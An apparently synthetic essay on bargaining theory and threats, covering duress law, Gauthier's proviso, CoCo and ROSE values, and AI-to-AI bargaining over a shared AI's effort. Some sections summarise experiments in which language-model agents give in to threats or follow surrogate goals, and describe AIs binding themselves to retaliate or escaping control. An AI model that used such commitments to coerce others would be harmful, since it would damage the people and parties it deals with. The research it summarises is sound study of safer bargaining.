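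Lord Hodge would have rejected the agent's claim even if the airline had known that it owed the money. Lord Burrows accepted that a supplier may demand a payment it isn't owed as a condition of a new contract, and Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between that and demanding a waiver. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, because companies often settle disputes without knowing who is right and their lawyers may reasonably disagree. Loke and Sin (2022), in *Constructing Lawful Act Duress*, describe the choice as between considering all the circumstances and asking what makes the demand unjustified. The majority's approach makes it harder to tell what would count as reprehensible in a new kind of case.

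An AI developer could end up in the travel agent's position. Suppose a cloud provider owes the developer a refund, cuts the developer's computing time as far as their contract allows, and will restore the time only if the developer gives up the refund. If the provider honestly thinks it owes nothing, neither judge would find duress. If the provider knows it owes the money, Lord Burrows would find duress, and Lord Hodge would look for worse conduct, such as false assurances that kept the developer from moving to another provider.

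### A licence with a political condition

Suppose a foundation owns the best collection of medical records for training an AI that helps doctors and also answers the public's questions. It has no duty to license the records. It tells a developer that it will refuse to license them unless the developer trains the model to favour the foundation's political views. The table compares this demand with two others that the foundation could back with the same refusal.

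| Account | "Pay us a fee" | "Protect the patients' privacy" | "Favour our politics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance view | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Pallikkathayil | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Lamond | Justified by the cost of the records | Justified by the patients' interests | Hard to justify |
| White | Permissible if the fee reflects real costs | Permissible | Wrong |
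| Kolodny | Worse the more the developer needs the records | Same | Same, but with more control over the developer |
| Anderson | Not enforcement | Not enforcement | Not enforcement |
| English law | No duress | No duress | No duress |

On the inheritance view, the foundation may threaten to refuse, whatever it wants in return, because it may refuse. Pallikkathayil would agree, because the developer has no right to veto the refusal. Both English judges would treat the political condition as a term of a new contract, which a supplier may insist on. American law might differ if the foundation and the developer already had a contract. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that Lord Hodge quotes, a threat is improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the recipient.

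Only Lamond's and White's accounts give a reason to object to the demand being unrelated to the records. Sharing a copy costs the foundation very little, so it may be withholding the records mainly because the developer wants them. On Lamond's account, it could justify withholding them by pointing to what it spent collecting the data or what it owes the patients, but its politics don't seem to justify keeping doctors from a better tool. White would object that the foundation should decide whether to share the records by weighing the benefit to the sick against privacy and cost. Instead, it lets the decision depend on whether the developer will promote its politics, much as Red lets his depend on whether Gold will pay.

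That argument is weaker if nothing important depends on the refusal. The owner of an archive of crossword puzzles doesn't need a moral reason to withhold it, so White would have less reason to object to a political condition on access. The connection between a demand and the thing withheld can also be a matter of degree. A newspaper might refuse to let a developer use its editorials in a model that argues against everything the newspaper stands for. That demand concerns how the developer uses the newspaper's work. A demand that the model favour the newspaper's party on every subject goes much further, and the newspaper and the developer would probably disagree about where the connection ends.

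*Unjust Enrichment* by Edelman and Bant, an Australian textbook that Lord Hodge cites, discusses whether a lawful threat is out of proportion to commercial goals. A court using this test could ask what commercial goal the foundation's political condition serves. But the book also supports courts' reluctance to set aside commercial bargains in this way, and Lord Hodge notes that English law hasn't adopted the idea.

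Accepting White's objection doesn't commit the parties to changing the disagreement point. The foundation still has the right to withhold its records, and the wrong lies in the condition it attaches to licensing them. The parties could instead agree not to bargain over the model's politics. Suppose that, as in the earlier case of the archive owner who was free to refuse, a licence without the political term gives the foundation 55 points and the developer 45. Suppose also that the term is worth 30 to the foundation and costs the developer 20 in lost customers. Including it raises the total from 100 to 110, which the Nash formula divides into 60 for the foundation and 50 for the developer. The developer gains too, because the foundation lowers its fee by 25 points in return for the political term.

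If the term cost the developer more than 30, the total would fall below 100, and the foundation could do better by dropping the term and taking a higher fee. So the formula includes the political term only when it increases the two sides' combined gain, and then neither side has much reason to complain. The calculation leaves out the losses of people who would use a slanted model without knowing it, and who do have reason to complain.

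## Counting only what a party would do anyway

White and Lamond both ask why a party attaches a condition to something it may lawfully do, but the answer is hard to turn into a disagreement point. A narrower question from bargaining theory is what the party would do once the talks had failed and it could gain nothing from the other side's fear. An option counts if the party would choose it then, and is a threat if the party chooses it only because the other side will make concessions to avoid it. Lamond's idea is similar, but he asks for a justification, while this test requires only a prediction of what the party would do.

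In the running example, building its own AI is worth 40 to A and sabotaging B is worth only 10, so A would build. The 75/25 split that depended on sabotage no longer applies, and the AI's effort is split 65/35 in A's favour. The parties don't have to decide whether B has a right to its computers or could reasonably have refused. The harm that A's competition would do to B still counts, because A would cause it anyway.

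The test doesn't exclude harm that benefits the party causing it. If sabotage won A enough of B's customers to be worth 45 to A, A would go through with it, and the disagreement point (45, −40) would give A 92.5. Similarly, the developer that copies the publishers' articles has 45 if it continues and 20 if it stops, so it would continue, and it gets the same 65 as when the baseline is the expected course of events.

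### Paying for the power to hurt

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, looks at what happens without such a test. The starting point is the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), a rule for dividing gains between players who can pay each other. Each player receives half of the largest total they could produce together. The rule then adds or subtracts half the result of an imaginary contest, in which each player tries to make its own payoff minus the other's as large as possible:

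A's CoCo value = ½ max(U_A + U_B) + ½ (result of the contest over U_A − U_B)

In the running example, the total is 100, and sabotage gives A a lead of 10 − (−40) = 50 in the contest. A's value is half the total plus half the lead, or 50 + 25 = 75, the same as in Nash's model where the parties choose their threats.

The parties never fight the contest, but either can gain by inventing a more harmful threat. Suppose A gets an option that makes no difference to A but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. A's lead in the contest grows by $1,000, so B has to pay A $500 not to use the option.

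*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that having more actions available never leaves a player worse off. In rough outline, the proof starts by supposing that A can take only the action that does best in the contest. A sensible B would then agree to the CoCo payoffs. By the axiom, A can't lose from getting its other actions back, so A must always get at least its CoCo value. The same argument applies to B, and since the two values add up to the total available, each player gets exactly its CoCo value.

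Diffractor rejects the step where A gets its other actions back. B might concede a lot to someone who was locked into harming it through no one's choice, but that is no reason to concede to someone who could do something else. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. If it has a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns swerving. Similarly, under the would-do-anyway test in the running example, an A that could only sabotage B would get 75, while an A that could also build its own AI gets 65.

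### Choosing the fallback

Diffractor instead uses a disagreement point where each party's action is its best response to what the other would do if negotiations broke down. The parties then split the gains over that point equally.

A Nash equilibrium meets this requirement, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each party follows instructions from a shared random signal, and no party can do better by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is one such signal. Parties who can coordinate on a deal can presumably coordinate on a fallback too, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute.

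Diffractor leaves two problems open. One is that a game can have many correlated equilibria. Suppose A and B each want to build a data centre, but the local grid can power only one. If only A builds, A gets 40 and B gets 10, and if only B builds, these payoffs are reversed. Each gets 0 if both build and 20 if neither does. It is an equilibrium for only A to build, for only B to build, or for them to toss a coin to decide who builds, which is worth 25 to each on average. If a deal is worth 100, A's share is 65, 35 or 50, depending on which of these is the fallback. The coin toss looks fairest, but the test gives no reason to choose it.

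The other problem concerns bargains among three or more parties. Diffractor would divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds as the parties join a coalition in random order. This requires knowing what each coalition could achieve alone, which depends on whether the parties outside it work together, compete or fight. In some of these bargains, no stable division improves on a Nash-equilibrium fallback. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback.

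### The ROSE value

The would-do-anyway test also has a problem when there are only two parties, which a simple threat from *Factors of extortion scenarios* can illustrate. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can spend $500 to press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Under the CoCo value, Bob would pay $4,750, which is more than she asks. Under the would-do-anyway test, he pays nothing, because Alice wouldn't spend $500 for no benefit. But if pressing the button earned her $2 instead of costing her $500, she would press it anyway, and an equal split of the gains from not pressing it would make Bob pay $5,001.

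A later proposal by Diffractor, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), removes this jump. With two players, the rule averages over who goes first. The first player assumes the other will act in its own interest, and pays it just enough to do what is best for the two together. The second player then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first player what it had secured, and keeps the rest. In the button case, Bob pays Alice only what she would gain by pressing.

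| Effect of pressing on Alice | CoCo value | Equal split from what Alice would do anyway | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs her $500 | Bob pays $4,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Earns her $2 | $5,001 | $5,001 | $2 |
| Earns her $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

When the parties can't pay each other and are dividing something like an AI's effort, a coin toss gives a simple way to calculate the ROSE division. The winner gets its way, up to the point where the other party would rather walk away. If payoffs trade off one for one, the ROSE division is the average of the two possible results. When A would build its own AI, A gets 90 if it wins the toss and 40 if it loses, for an average of 65. When A is committed to sabotage, it gets 100 or 10, for an average of 55. So A would do better to build, even if it could bind itself to sabotage. If A can't build, sabotage still helps it, since A would get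 only 50 if things stayed as they were.

The ROSE value resists threats to press a button that destroys the same amount whatever the victim does. It is weaker against conditional threats, where A spoils all of B's choices except giving in. It still rewards these threats, but in proportion to what A gains rather than how much B would suffer. If both sides become very good at them, the result approaches a coin toss over who wins outright. Diffractor proved that the rule is the only one that meets a short list of requirements when one player acts and the other can only pay, but had no equally satisfying proof for games where both can act. Some bargains without money also have several ROSE points, so the parties would have to bargain again over which to use.

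A reader raised a different worry, using the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Since he has no other use for the loaf, he gets about a cent for it under the ROSE value. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking. A developer with a finished model that costs nothing to share would be in the same position.

### Extortion and trade

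Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI alignment, combines the would-do-anyway idea with a baseline. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, he describes a sequence in which one player threatens, the other surrenders or resists, and the first then decides whether to carry out the threat. It is extortion if:

- The threatener likes surrender best, and the victim likes it less than the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat.
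- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it or never having made it.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

Someone who threatens to walk away from a profitable trade may meet the second condition, since he would lose the profit too, but he doesn't meet the third, because walking away would leave the other side no worse off than it was before the bargaining began.

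Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in practice because people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could place missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple may not be the blackmailer he appears to be. Perhaps the couple just happened to walk into his shot, or perhaps only photographers who work near places where such couples meet earn enough to stay in business.

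The would-do-anyway test avoids some of these disputes. We only need to know what the photographer would do with the pictures if the couple refused to pay. Publication counts as his alternative if he would sell them to a newspaper, and as a threat if he would delete them. How he came to be there doesn't matter, although many people would think it should.

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong describes a case where an extorter would carry out his threat even if he knew the target would never pay. An extorter with twenty targets may want one of them to resist, because hurting that one scares the other nineteen into complying. A business partner who ruins deals gains much less from his reputation, because others can avoid dealing with him.

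The test seems to count the extorter's threat, since he would carry it out anyway. The parties could fix the test by excluding any benefit that comes from frightening others into paying. They would then ask what the extorter would do if none of the twenty could be frightened. This works in principle, but a company can usually find another explanation for a costly attack on a rival.

### Making the threat real

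A party can get round the test in a more general way by changing what it would do if talks failed. A could sign a contract that penalises it for not carrying out the sabotage, or hand its decisions to an AI trained to retaliate against any refusal. Sabotage would then really follow failed talks, so the disagreement point returns to (10, −40) and A's share to 75. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* pointed out that an equilibrium fallback gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. The same commenter argued that a party free to choose its policy could choose to follow through on its threats.

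The natural reply is to apply the test one step earlier and ask whether A would have trained the retaliating AI if it had known that B would ignore it. If not, the training was itself a threat, and B should bargain as though it had never happened. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes the same point with a boulder rolling towards you. You should get out of the way if your reaction has no effect on how many more boulders will come, but not if doing so encourages people to turn themselves into boulders.

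B doesn't have to refuse every time to remove the incentive. If A demands 75 and B accepts with 84% probability, A can expect 0.84 × 75 + 0.16 × 10 = 64.6, slightly less than the 65 it would have had without the retaliating AI. B's own expected payoff is 14.6, compared with 25 if it always gave in. B takes this loss, and a 16% chance of being sabotaged, so that it won't face such demands.

The policy works only if A learns of it before training its AI. If A has already trained the AI, B suffers the retaliation and deters only future opponents. B also has to work out why A's AI retaliates. A might have trained it to protect its data centres from attackers, and would have done that even if it never bargained with B. A could also commit to ignoring B's policy, just as B ignores A's commitment. If both do this, neither can back down, even to avoid a conflict that harms them both.

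### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to make failed bargains less harmful, without settling who is in the right. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice tells the agent she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can train his agent in advance to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way at the same cost. But if the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

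In the running example, A would threaten to burn 10 points of its own resources instead of sabotaging B. If the talks failed, B would then have 20 instead of −40. But B's agent would respond as it would to a threat of sabotage, so the split would still be 75/25. Surrogate goals therefore don't help a party that objects to the terms. The unchanged split may also make them easier to agree on, because the threatener gives up nothing and nobody has to assess whether its demand is legitimate.

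Alice, the threatener, has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent cares equally about both. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't understand surrogate goals and makes that threat anyway.

To test whether language models can follow such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how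 often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

They tried four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained the surrogate goal to the model and told it to act accordingly.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps:** the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The model that responds never sees that the real threat is harmless.
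- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and simple prompting did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour there by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with a little over 5% for prompting with step-by-step reasoning, about 9% for fine-tuning, and more than 10% for prompting without such reasoning.

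These results come from older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and some needed special instructions for the experiment to work. Some models almost never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a company in a real dispute might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The experiments tested only how the target responds, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

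### Bargaining over a successor's specification

AI systems may eventually make such commitments themselves. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes how two AIs might bargain if they can bind themselves in ways that people can't. His examples of what they might bargain over include the specification of a successor they train together.

The model has two phases. The first ends when each AI knows exactly which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. In the second, each reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide what is at stake accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it said it would, which may be to leave things alone or to start a conflict.

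Before that moment, each AI can restrict its own future choices, for example by committing never to accept less than half or by handing the negotiation to another AI with a surrogate goal. A commitment can depend on the other side's procedure. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if refused. An AI can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to. A's AI has little reason to bind itself to demanding 75% of the successor's effort if B's AI won't find out in time to be influenced. But if both AIs refuse to learn about each other's commitments and commit to high demands, they may discover too late that the demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium.

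The result of the would-do-anyway test depends on when the parties apply it. If they apply it after the AIs have chosen their procedures, it allows every threat that either AI has bound itself to carry out. To exclude those threats, they would have to ask what each AI would have done before it made any commitments, and they might have no record of that. DiGiovanni mentions that developers could take the earlier precaution of writing strong norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. His model doesn't represent such choices by developers. It also covers only two AIs at a time, so it leaves out the extorter who attacks one target to frighten nineteen others.

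## Limiting walk-away options by rights and boundaries

Under the would-do-anyway test, sabotage still counts if A would profit from it. Parties who object to that need a way to exclude acts that are wrong even though they pay. They can keep the bargaining formula and limit what goes into it:

1. List what each party could do if the talks failed.
2. Strike out the options that the chosen moral test bars.
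3. Work out what the parties would do with the options that remain, and use the resulting payoffs as the disagreement point.
4. Apply the Nash formula.

In the running example, A can leave things as they are, build its own AI or sabotage B, and B can only leave things as they are. If the test bars sabotage, A builds and gets 65. If the test also bars building, only (20, 20) remains and A gets 50.

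The third step needs its own rule, because A might choose whichever permitted option hurts B most. Suppose A could also start a lawful price war that would leave A with 25 and B with −15. In Nash's 1953 game, A would threaten the price war, because it puts A 40 ahead of B, while building puts A only 30 ahead. A's share would then be 70. If A's walk-away option is instead whatever A would do anyway, A would build and get 65. So parties who have barred wrongful acts still have to decide whether a permitted act may serve as a threat.

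Ruling out options doesn't help with something that has already happened. If A has already bought all the chips, the purchase isn't something A could do if the talks failed, so it can't be ruled out. Parties who object to the purchase first have to imagine the situation before it, in which B could build its own AI if the talks failed.

### Gauthier's proviso

The best-known version of this procedure comes from *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986), which tries to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. Gauthier's starting point for the bargain excludes whatever a party gained by making someone else worse off. He calls this rule the proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. He rejects starting from the threat point, which he associates with Harsanyi and which gives the 75/25 split in the running example.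 He also rejects starting from the outcome people would reach without cooperating, which he associates with the economist James Buchanan.

The proviso forbids gaining *through* another person's loss, but it doesn't forbid all harm. In one of his examples, people fish along a river, and someone upstream dumps waste that kills many of the fish further down. This need not violate the proviso, because the polluter would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream.

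By the same reasoning, A may build its own AI. B loses 10 points as a result, but A would do at least as well if B didn't exist. The developer that copies the publishers' articles fails the test, since without the publishers it would have nothing to copy. Sabotage also fails, though this is less obvious because A would lose 10 points by carrying it out. But threatening sabotage raises A's share from 50 to 75, and A couldn't make that gain without B.

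A dangerous AI is harder to classify. If an accident at A's data centre could harm B, the danger resembles the waste in the river, and A doesn't profit from B's exposure to it. B could reply that A saves money by skipping safety work and leaves B to bear the risk.

The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's summary of the argument, which seems stricter because it also requires that nobody start the bargain worse off than she would have been with no interaction. If competition counts as interaction, B should start from 20 instead of 10. If A still starts from 40, the split is 60/40.

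Gauthier derives rights to person and property from the proviso rather than assuming them. This lets him answer the circularity objection that Wertheimer's test faces, but only if people accept the proviso.

### Why a coerced bargain may not last

Self-interested parties might wonder why they should accept the proviso, since it takes away some of the stronger side's advantage. Gauthier answers with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on forcing the slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from the force. Both sides would be better off if the slaves served voluntarily and the masters gave up the chains, so they agree to do this. But once freed, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, because they agreed only under a force that is now gone. In the summary, Gauthier says of someone who seizes his goods and then proposes a deal that "I may be compelled to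 accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

The same thing could happen in the running example. B accepts 25 because sabotage would leave it with −40. A year later, B's security has improved and A can no longer sabotage it. If the talks reopened, the disagreement point would be (40, 10) and B could expect 35, so B would have a reason to break the old agreement. Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or one side's better technology.

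How much this matters for an AI depends on what B still contributes after signing. If the system needs fresh data, chips or staff from B every month, B can stop supplying them. If A and B train the objective into a finished model that A controls, B may have nothing left to withhold, and A might keep its 75% for as long as the model runs.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman raise a different problem for Gauthier, who wants people to be disposed to comply only with fair agreements. They object that refusing an unfair bargain is almost never rational unless you expect others to refuse too. B gets −40 if it alone turns down 25, but A would have little reason to threaten any company if all those it might approach would turn down such terms. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) tries to solve the problem by amending Gauthier's definition of the disposition. The objection suggests that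 a filter is safer for an industry to adopt together than for one weak party to adopt alone.

### Boundaries as a place to walk away to

The filtering procedure changes only the calculation, so A can still sabotage B after the parties have struck sabotage off the list. Critch (2022) starts from this practical problem in *«Boundaries», Part 1*. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that each party has a fixed payoff to fall back on. But people can respond to what happens in the talks by changing each other's payoffs outside them. For example, if somebody makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of going home. Critch concludes that a fallback works as a disagreement point only if something protects it.

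For Critch, the protection comes from boundaries. He means whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or in the way information flows, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. He offers three questions as research ideas for finding the disagreement point, each for use if the answer to the one before it is no:

- Does a physical boundary already separate the parties, and is it strong?
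- Does a social convention protect the boundary?
- Would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries if they had chosen behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which party they would be?

A cannot sabotage B's computers if B's firewall is strong enough to stop it. If the firewall is weak, laws against hacking can still protect them. If A and B are countries with no effective law between them, they have to ask what they would have agreed to before either knew which would have the better hackers. On any of these grounds, B's walk-away option is to keep using its own computers and data undisturbed.

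Customers are not inside B's boundary, so A may compete for them, and the split is 65/35. The chips weren't inside it either when A bought them. An AI that might escape A's control is different. Critch thinks whether AI will cause human extinction depends largely on whether boundaries around bodies, minds, territory and cyberspace will hold. B could therefore argue that building such an AI threatens its boundary even if A never intends to cross it.

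Boundaries are easier to observe than many rights, but they don't always deserve respect. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* asked how the theory would identify arbitrary boundaries that ought to be violated. For instance, a company could put a firewall around stolen data, but that would not mean it should keep the data. Another commenter suggested that when a boundary fails, the parties may fall back to a tighter, less comfortable one and bargain from there, escalating again if that bargain fails.

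### What idealised bargainers would accept

Another way to choose the fallback is to ask what the parties would accept under better conditions than the real ones. Every social contract theory describes an initial situation from which people make their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this situation with what bargaining theorists call the "no agreement position", so designing it is also a way of choosing the fallback.

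Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that developers should align each AI system with norms that the affected people negotiate for its role, instead of trying to maximise everyone's combined preferences. Where real negotiation is impractical, the norms could be those that people would hypothetically agree on. On the thinner of two standards they discuss, an agreement is fair if everyone gains relative to an "originally fair bargaining position" and the agreement meets some symmetry conditions. On the thicker standard, which they favour, the developer must be able to justify the AI's goals to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

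In one of their examples, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but society could still give the copyright holders a veto. The publishers in the earlier example could then start bargaining from the position in which nobody copies their work, and they would get 60 points instead of 35.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what happens if people can't agree. If each party's AI has little effect on anyone else, each party can run its own and lose only the benefits of cooperation. If the systems do serious harm to outsiders, disagreement could lead to conflict or let some operators gain while others lose. This supports accepting "we will build our own" as a fallback when the AI is harmless, but gives a reason to question it when the AI is dangerous.

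Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to estimate such agreements themselves. They define a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off than her best outside option, provided that nobody deceives, manipulates or coerces her. Their ideal agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline", as in Nash's bargaining solution. Since working this out takes a lot of computation, an AI would use simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

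They tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves but produced the most text. Models that only followed rules did poorly on the second half. When the researchers let a model choose its method, it usually simulated a negotiation only in the harder cases. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and they varied the rules, benefits and harms but not what the parties could threaten. An AI that simulated the bargain between A and B would still need to know which non-cooperative baseline to use, because if the simulated B fears sabotage, the simulation will produce 75/25.

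Rawls begins from equality. Otsuka explains that Rawls contrasted this benchmark with measuring gains from people's present positions in an unequal society, where earlier injustice has already affected their bargaining power. Under an equal benchmark, A and B split the AI's effort 50/50, regardless of how A got its lead. Gauthier would let A keep a lead it gained without worsening anyone's position.

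### The A-and-B bargain under four tests

The table applies four tests to the running example. The total to divide is 100 in each row.

| Test | What happens without a deal | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything counts | A sabotages B | (10, −40) | 75 | 25 |
| Only what A would do anyway | A builds its own AI | (40, 10) | 65 | 35 |
| Rights that bar building a dangerous rival | Things stay as they are | (20, 20) | 50 | 50 |
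| A's chip purchases undone | Both build their own AIs | (40, 40) | 50 | 50 |

The first row assumes that A would carry out its threat. In the second row, A builds because building is worth more to it than sabotage. A test based on B's rights also gives 65/35 if A's AI endangers nobody.

The third row adds the assumptions that A's AI would be dangerous and that B has a right not to bear the danger without its consent. The filter then removes both building and sabotage. If A could make its AI safe by giving up 6 points, building would become permissible again and leave A with 34. The disagreement point would be (34, 10), and A would get 62. So this test gives A a reason to make its AI safe even if it expects never to build it.

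The fourth row uses the chip-purchase variant, in which B could have built an AI with half of the chips. It gives the same division as the third row, but because of what B could have done rather than how dangerous A's AI would be. The parties can also apply both tests. If any AI that A or B built alone would be dangerous, the rights test bars B from building one even with its chips back, so the disagreement point is again (20, 20).

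### The case for letting power count

Thomas Hobbes would not have ruled out any walk-away options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and he seems to have thought, like Thomas Aquinas, that people who act from fear still act voluntarily. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that someone who promises a thief money in return for his life has to pay, unless the civil law releases him, and that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear has to keep it.

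A good reason for this view is that if agreements made from fear didn't bind anyone, two countries at war could never trust a peace treaty, and the weaker side would lose its best way of ending the war. Two countries that fear each other's AI programmes might have the same problem, since any treaty between them would be made partly from fear.

Hobbes also thought that promises are too weak to restrain people unless some power can enforce them, and that nothing is unjust until such a power exists. On that view, a government can bar sabotage and enforce the ban on two companies under its control, but two countries with no authority above them have no shared standard of justice for deciding which walk-away options are legitimate.

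Buchanan started from what people would have without any law. They would divide their time between producing things, taking them from others and defending what they have, until nobody could do better by changing the mix. In his view, people make their first agreement from that position, such as agreeing to stop stealing and save the cost of locks. The terms must reflect what each person could take and hold, because otherwise the strong would do better to refuse. Weikard, comparing several theories of the social contract, calls this kind of position "radical liberalism". It needs only weak assumptions, and people can put its rules into practice, but it leaves out some common ideas of fairness.

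Buchanan's starting point can differ from the threat point. In the running example, A would build rather than sabotage B, so the starting point is (40, 10) and the split is 65/35. If sabotage were worth 45 to A, Buchanan's starting point would include sabotage, but Gauthier's would not.

His argument that the strong won't sign also doesn't require the parties to count everything in the disagreement point. A 50/50 split gives A more than the 40 it could get by building, and more than it could get by sabotage, even when sabotage is worth 45. A might hold out for 65, but it would lose by walking away.

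Buchanan's objection is stronger if A's own AI would be worth 60 to A. Excluding that option would give A only 50, so A would leave and build the AI unless someone could stop it. The parties could compute the split from (20, 20) but raise A's share to 60, the least that would keep A in the agreement. This resembles the outside option principle, under which an option matters only if it beats the deal. A would get less than the 75 it would get from a disagreement point of (60, 10), but the split would still reward A for being able to do something that B considers wrong.

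### When the parties use different tests

So far we have assumed that A and B use the same test. Suppose instead that A counts whatever it would do anyway and claims 65, while B, which thinks A has no right to build, claims 50. The claims total 115, so the talks can fail even though both believe they are being fair.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied a similar problem with AI agents that different people train separately. In one of their games, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent could defend Bach as fair because it gives the larger total, Stravinsky because it is more equal, or a coin toss between the two because it maximises the product of the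 expected payoffs.

The researchers trained agents on repeated versions of this game and on a game about collecting coins. They also used games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and there separately trained agents typically cooperated when paired. In the games with several fair outcomes, pairs did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In the coin game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow another fair standard as cheating and punished it. A could make the same mistake if it took B's refusal for bad faith.

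Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of standards it could accept. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it chose again from its list instead of punishing the partner. Cooperation improved greatly and failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If one agent accepts two standards and its partner accepts only one, they end up using the partner's standard.

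Their agents knew each other's payoffs and disagreed about how to divide them, not about which walk-away options count. The two disagreements are related, though, because three of the four standards the researchers list (Nash's, Kalai–Smorodinsky's and an egalitarian one) measure gains from a disagreement point. Two agents could both use Nash's formula and still fail to agree because they started from different disagreement points. In DiGiovanni's more recent model of AI bargaining, two AIs can fail in a similar way if they commit to incompatible demands.

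If A and B bargain over which test to use, they have to decide what happens if that bargain fails. Suppose they are looking for a share for A between 50 and 65. The Nash formula gives 65 when measured from A's disagreement point of (40, 10) and 50 when measured from B's, which is (20, 20). Each test's disagreement point leads back to the share that test already gives, so the formula can't settle which test to use.

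They could meet halfway at 57.5, but that would reward whoever adopted the more extreme test. If B claimed 60 instead of 50, for example because it represents more people, the halfway point would fall to 52.5 for A. A and B could agree on a test more easily before knowing which of them would be ahead, but they already know.

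## Building a rival AI

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, that can either deploy one very powerful AI together or build one each. If they can't agree on how far a shared system should serve each of them, they will probably build separate ones. A couple who did the same with household robots could end up with two that get in each other's way, but the nations could end up in an arms race that leaves each with less time to make its own system safe.

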